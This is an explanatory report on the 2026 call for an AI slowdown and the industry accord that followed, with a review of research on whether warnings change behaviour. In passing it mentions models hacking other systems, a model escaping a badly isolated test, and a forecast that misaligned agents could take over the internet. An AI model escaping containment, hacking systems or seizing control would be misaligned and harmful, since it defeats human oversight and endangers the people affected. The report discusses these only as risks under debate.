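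OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, before Amodei's essay. In September Altman said OpenAI would postpone its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but a company can delay selling shares without slowing its research. On the day of the accord, OpenAI announced a range of products that make its AI more independent. Hassabis and Musk had endorsed the call, but no comparable delay is known at Google DeepMind or xAI.

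The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing frontier AI development. So far, the government has agreed to a hotline and declined to do more. Amodei's request that companies admit evaluators has been more successful. Anthropic complied, and the accord includes a weaker version of this request for five other companies.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the call. Amodei wrote the essays and runs Anthropic, which acted on them, so its delay shows what he decided but is little evidence of whether his warning persuaded anyone else. Anthropic says no incident caused the delay. It had also started moving engineers to security work in April. The accord was a response to a summer of hacking incidents as well as to the essay, and its clause about models hacking other systems suggests that the incidents influenced it.

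The firmest slowdown of the year came from the government, before the employees' letter. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it, according to Fortune (2026). These orders limited who could use the models but did not affect how fast the companies built new ones. They still show that an administration opposed to new safety rules can hold back a frontier model.

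As a side effect, the accord may make legislation less likely, since officials who regard it as a solution can cite it against any proposed law, and so can the companies. Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for waiting. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, though that may reflect other news.

Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the prospects for a bill, but Trump could veto it. Anthropic must also decide that month whether to extend its training delay. It has promised to do so if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, but by then its competitors will have had six more weeks to catch up.

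## What research shows about the effects of warnings

A public campaign like the 2026 call for a slowdown happens only once, so nobody can observe what companies and governments would have done without it. Experimenters can come closer to seeing a warning's effect by showing it to some people and not to others. Most of their experiments involve ordinary people making small decisions, but they can test some common beliefs about warnings, including that frightening people backfires. Before these experiments, philosophers and sociologists had worked out part of the problem by reasoning about what happens when people hear a prediction about themselves.

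### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction about people can change what they do. In his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert Merton imagined a financially sound bank whose customers hear a false rumour that it is about to fail. Because they believe the rumour, they rush to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals cause the bank to fail.

Merton had described the opposite case in 1936. Karl Marx had predicted that wealth would become concentrated and workers would grow steadily poorer. Merton argued that this prediction encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had described. A warning is self-defeating if it proves wrong because people acted on it, but it has usually served its purpose.

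The argument over AI includes both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions. A warning that a model will escape from a badly isolated test defeats itself if it leads developers to isolate their tests properly. The claim that rivals will build dangerous AI whatever anyone else does can fulfil itself. Even if each company would wait as long as the others did, a company that expects the others to cheat has a reason to cheat first, just as a customer who expects a bank run has a reason to withdraw money early. The claim may still be true, since some banks really are insolvent and some rivals may really be unwilling to wait. A company that uses the claim to justify going ahead therefore needs evidence about its rivals, because its own behaviour will soon give them reason to believe the same about it.

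### Jonas and the worse forecast

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people should give forecasts of disaster more weight than forecasts of success. He thought the effects of modern technology reached too far for anyone to predict them reliably, so decision-makers would always face both kinds of forecast. He accepted that people may gamble with their own property, but thought nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence for any benefit, because a missed benefit may still be available later, while extinction is permanent. He also thought it unjust to mock alarmists when a disaster fails to arrive, since their warnings may have helped prevent it.

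This reasoning works best when one choice risks something irreversible and the other only takes time. A short delay before letting a model build its successor fits that description fairly well. A long unilateral pause fits it less well, because opponents fear a different disaster, in which a hostile government gets the most powerful AI first. Under Jonas's rule, people should take both fears seriously, but the rule doesn't help them choose between the two. To choose, they have to estimate which disaster is more likely, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. They also need some minimum standard of evidence, since people can imagine a way for almost anything to end the world.

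### Dupuy and the disaster nobody believes in

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took up Jonas's argument in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), whose title roughly means "for an enlightened doomsaying". He thought the main obstacle was that people can know a disaster is coming without believing it. If they hear that it is avoidable, they carry on as before because they assume somebody will prevent it, and if they hear that it is certain, they do nothing because they conclude that acting won't matter.

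Dupuy proposes treating a future disaster as already fixed and deciding what to do now by looking back from it, while keeping a small chance that it will not happen. Treating it as fixed makes it feel real, and the small chance gives people a reason to act. He illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah's neighbours have ignored his predictions of a flood, so he dresses in mourning and tells them he is grieving for them, because they will die tomorrow and nobody will be left to grieve afterwards. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that the prediction will become false.

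This is logically difficult, because if the carpenter succeeds, the future was never fixed. Dupuy knows this and accepts some paradox in order to be believed. The practical difficulty is greater, because an official can privately imagine a catastrophe as fixed to plan better, but if the official tells the public that it is almost certain, people will take this as a forecast and later judge it as one.

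### What exaggeration costs

We can judge a warning by its effect as well as its truth, as long as we keep the two judgments separate. A warning's likely effect can justify speaking up about an improbable danger, but a speaker who calls the danger probable to get results is misleading people, even if the results are good.

Exaggeration is also often unnecessary. Suppose a ministry can spend £1 million on backups that would save £500 million if a certain cyberattack occurred. The backups are worth buying if the chance of the attack is above 0.2%. An expert who puts the chance at 2% can justify the purchase without claiming it is 50%.

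Now suppose the same expert warns of ten separate attacks, each with a 2% chance. There is an 82% chance that none of them will happen, so the ministry has no reason to complain about ten quiet outcomes if the expert said 2% each time. But if the expert said 50% each time, the stated odds implied only about a one in a thousand chance of that result. The ministry will then reasonably stop listening, and may ignore an eleventh warning.

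Tornado warnings provide some evidence that false alarms make later warnings less effective. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where more of the earlier warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths, presumably because people took the later warnings less seriously. AI warnings are much rarer and vaguer, so the effect won't be the same size, but a warning with a date puts the speaker's credibility at risk. In September 2026 Amodei feared that misaligned agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If this hasn't happened by September 2027, people will disagree about whether he was wrong, partly because "could" covers anything from a remote chance to a likely one.

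### A threat with something to do about it

Experiments suggest that it matters whether a warning gives people something to do, as the carpenter in Anders's story had an ark to build. Researchers use the term "fear appeal" for a message meant to frighten people into following its advice. The largest analysis of such messages, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 participants, mostly from experiments on health. Each experiment compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none.

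On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This means the average person who saw a frightening message was further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect. That is a modest but useful improvement for something as cheap as a leaflet.

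The effect was about twice as large, 0.43 against 0.21, when the message included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will work. The usual explanation is that people who feel threatened ask themselves whether the recommended action would protect them. They can reduce their fear by acting if they think it would, or by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message is nonsense if they think it wouldn't.

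Comparing averages across experiments gives weak evidence of cause, because messages with efficacy statements may differ from those without them in other ways. But some experiments varied the statement directly. In Wong and Cappella's experiment on smoking, a threat with a weak efficacy message had almost no effect on smokers' intentions to quit (−0.01, 277 people), while a threat with a strong one had an effect of 0.81 (278 people).

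Several of the other results bear on warnings about AI:

- Messages with a high level of fear did no better than messages with a moderate level. Only 21 samples tested this, but it suggests that a speaker who exaggerates may lose trust and gain nothing.
- Fear worked better for a single action, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than for one that people had to repeat (0.21). Signing a letter is a single action, while slowing down AI development means holding back month after month.
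- Tannenbaum and colleagues could not test whether the source of the message matters, because most of the experiments did not describe it well enough. They suspect that people respond better to a respected institution than to a company with something to sell.

Fear appeals can backfire, but they usually don't. One meta-analysis found no circumstances in which they backfired on average, although they did in some individual experiments, including several small ones on drunk driving. Other researchers think that fear mostly provokes defensiveness. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces this disagreement back decades and notes that official and campaigning bodies are also divided. In a vaccination experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

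### Sharing a post and planting a tree

The effect of a warning also depends on what researchers measure. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 messages and exercises about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, 2024). They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share information on social media. They also measured effort, by letting people do up to eight pages of dull number-checking and paying for a real tree for each page completed.

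| What they measured | Most effective approach | Change compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making the problem feel close | up 2.3% |
| Support for policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | up 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | up 12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | no improvement, and some approaches reduced it |

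Provoking negative emotions got more people to share information than any other approach, but it appeared to reduce the number of trees they planted. Fatigue may explain part of the reduction, because the approaches that reduced planting also took the longest and people had limited time for the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, five approaches increased planting, but provoking negative emotions was not one of them.

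The effects on belief and policy support look small partly because belief already averaged about 86 out of 100, leaving little room for it to rise. A later study of the same kind, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people their carbon footprint, a method that large environmental bodies promote, did not change their behaviour. Popular ways of warning people can apparently stay in use for years without anyone checking whether they work.

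Research on vaccination warnings also rarely measures behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear improved attitudes and intentions in many of them. Only one measured whether people got vaccinated, and there the fear appeal made no difference. Changing people's intentions does change their behaviour, but by less. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in 2006 and found that changing intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by 0.36.

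### Experiments on warnings about AI

Critics of the 2023 letters said talk of extinction distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

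Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The main sign of a reduction came in the second experiment, where people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

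These experiments are good evidence that readers can worry about two things at once. Institutions may find it harder, because a regulator with ten inspectors can't assign all of them to both hiring software and biological risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The participants also read only a few items, while a minister may hear about a subject for years.

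Campaigners have also asked what kind of warning makes people want to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best and messages about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last of the six themes overall.

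This method can rank messages against one another but can't show whether any of them works, because everyone in the test received one. It also relies on people to predict their own behaviour. Each theme had only three messages, and one badly received message pulled down the average for mental health. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with political action. They tended to think retraining was their own responsibility.

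To explain why warnings about extinction did poorly, Trippenbach and colleagues rely partly on a theory that reminders of death make people defensive. Research on fear appeals gives this explanation little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, and the results from the 89 that involved messages mentioning death did not follow the theory's predictions. A simpler explanation is that people know what losing a job would mean for them and can imagine what a politician might do about it.

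Warnings about current problems and future catastrophes can also be combined. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the Hugging Face attack, and only then raising future catastrophes. The test was small and had no control group, but the order makes sense because each step gives people evidence for the next.

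A live event can change minds more than a headline can, at least among people who choose to attend. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad rose from about 51% to 57%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

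The study had no control group, the speaker helped write the paper, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree. The difference between newcomers and experts is still plausible, because people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them for an hour.

Reassuring messages also change opinion. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI and the environment reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). Companies with large advertising budgets can therefore counteract a warning without disputing it.

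### From opinions to decisions

Polling suggests that US voters want stricter regulation of frontier AI than they have. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and only 16% wanted to override state AI laws. The institute favours regulation, and its poll made people choose between two options, which can make opinions look firmer than they are. But even a much smaller majority would be hard to reconcile with the fact that Congress has passed no frontier safety law.

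People can favour a policy without caring much about it. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in which AI ranked below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. Politicians lose few votes by ignoring a subject that voters rank low, and lobbyists then have more influence. Warnings could make voters care more about AI, but an experiment that measures only agreement won't detect that effect.

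People may also support a rule while continuing to do what it would forbid. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment with 993 parents, about half of whom read that unrestricted AI tools might erode children's quantitative skills. On average, those who read this came to believe that the tools did harm in the long run. Their demand for the tools barely changed, but they became more willing to support restrictions that applied to everyone. Parents may fear that other children will get ahead if only their own give up the tools.

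AI companies have behaved in much the same way. Their leaders accept the danger, ask for common rules and mostly keep developing AI. The experiment suggests that this isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since parents with no commercial motive did the same. It also suggests that people who warn about AI are more likely to succeed if they ask for a rule that binds every company than if they ask each company to stop on its own.

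Executives and ministers differ from survey participants in other ways. They hear counterarguments from colleagues and rivals, answer to investors or voters, and may lose their jobs if they act on a warning that proves wrong. There are also too few of them for a large experiment. Advocates sometimes persuade them in private meetings. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against opening with extinction when addressing the public, but reports that three people at the campaign group ControlAI used that opening to win public support for AI safety measures from more than a hundred parliamentarians. Publicly supporting a measure is a kind of decision, but an easier one for a politician than voting for a law that a large company opposes.

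### Did warnings speed up the race?

The most serious criticism of early warnings about AI is that they inspired people to build it. OpenAI is the usual example, and the record largely supports the criticism. In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that AI smarter than humans could destroy humanity, and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early in 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Musk, Altman and several others announced OpenAI that December.

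Altman has since said much the same. In 2023 he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence since the early 2000s, had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took such ideas seriously. Altman was in a position to know, though he may have enjoyed teasing a critic. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of their own worries about safety, so people who feared advanced AI contributed to the founding or funding of three of the leading developers.

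It is harder to say how much faster AI advanced as a result. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and had the money to continue without OpenAI, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models. But OpenAI committed to very large language models earlier than most, and the success of ChatGPT made its competitors hurry. The warnings probably brought the race forward, but nobody can say whether by months or years.

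Altman's message to Musk shows how a prediction can help fulfil itself. He expected others to build AI regardless, so he helped create another company to build it. The message also shows what can happen when people accept a threat but have no agreed response. Bostrom's readers in 2014 had no treaty to support or regulator to call. A few were rich and capable enough to choose their own response, and they chose to build AI first. Later warnings that named a common action, such as admitting outside evaluators, left less room for people to choose their own response.

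Some critics argue more broadly that describing AI as dangerously powerful advertises it to governments and investors. Hoes and Gilardi did find that warnings made AI seem more capable of catastrophe, which might encourage an ambitious general to pursue it. But successful AI systems are far more effective advertisements. China published its plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017, two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go player in a Chinese town. Governments that watched the match had little need of warnings to see that AI might be powerful.

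### Warnings as marketing

A company that warns about its own product may be boasting. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it. The decision brought the company a lot of publicity, and some researchers called it a stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. People who remember this have some reason to be sceptical when a company holds back another model.

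*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the steps in the claim that AI companies warn of extinction as marketing. It finds weak support for the causal step, that such warnings increase investment. Investment in AI and talk of extinction grew together, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both, because it attracted investors and alarmed people. The paper adds that companies also worry publicly about immediate harms, because these can damage their brands. Marketing may still be a motive in particular cases, but a rise in investment after a warning is poor evidence that the warning caused it.

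If the warnings are meant to win the public's trust, they have not worked very well. In the five-country survey, 42% of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Customers and investors might respond differently. Testing this directly would require showing them the same product with and without a warning.

A company's motive for making a claim matters less when outsiders can check it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing Mythos Preview as exceptionally good at hacking, but AISI tested the model and also found a very large jump in hacking ability. Outsiders can't test a company's estimate that AI might kill everyone within ten years in this way, so the company's motive deserves more weight.

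### Polarisation and fatalism

Amodei blames the more extreme warnings of 2023 and 2024 for polarising the politics of AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and its economic effects. They started from the observation that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, which gives some reason to doubt Amodei's claim. But politicians and company leaders can be polarised when most voters are not, so he may still be right about Washington.

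The last common objection is that people who hear too often about the end of the world give up. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 young people in ten countries by Caroline Hickman and colleagues, 56% agreed that humanity was doomed because of climate change. But a survey like this can't show whether they thought so because of warnings or because they had watched governments do too little.

In experiments, frightening messages usually help, but they help much less when they offer nothing to do. Provoking negative emotions about the climate got people to share information but not to plant trees. At Harvard, agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96% after the talk, which suggests that the audience had not given up, though people can call a problem a priority and still think it hopeless. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether listeners thought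 anything could still be done. Adding that question would make the next such survey much more useful.
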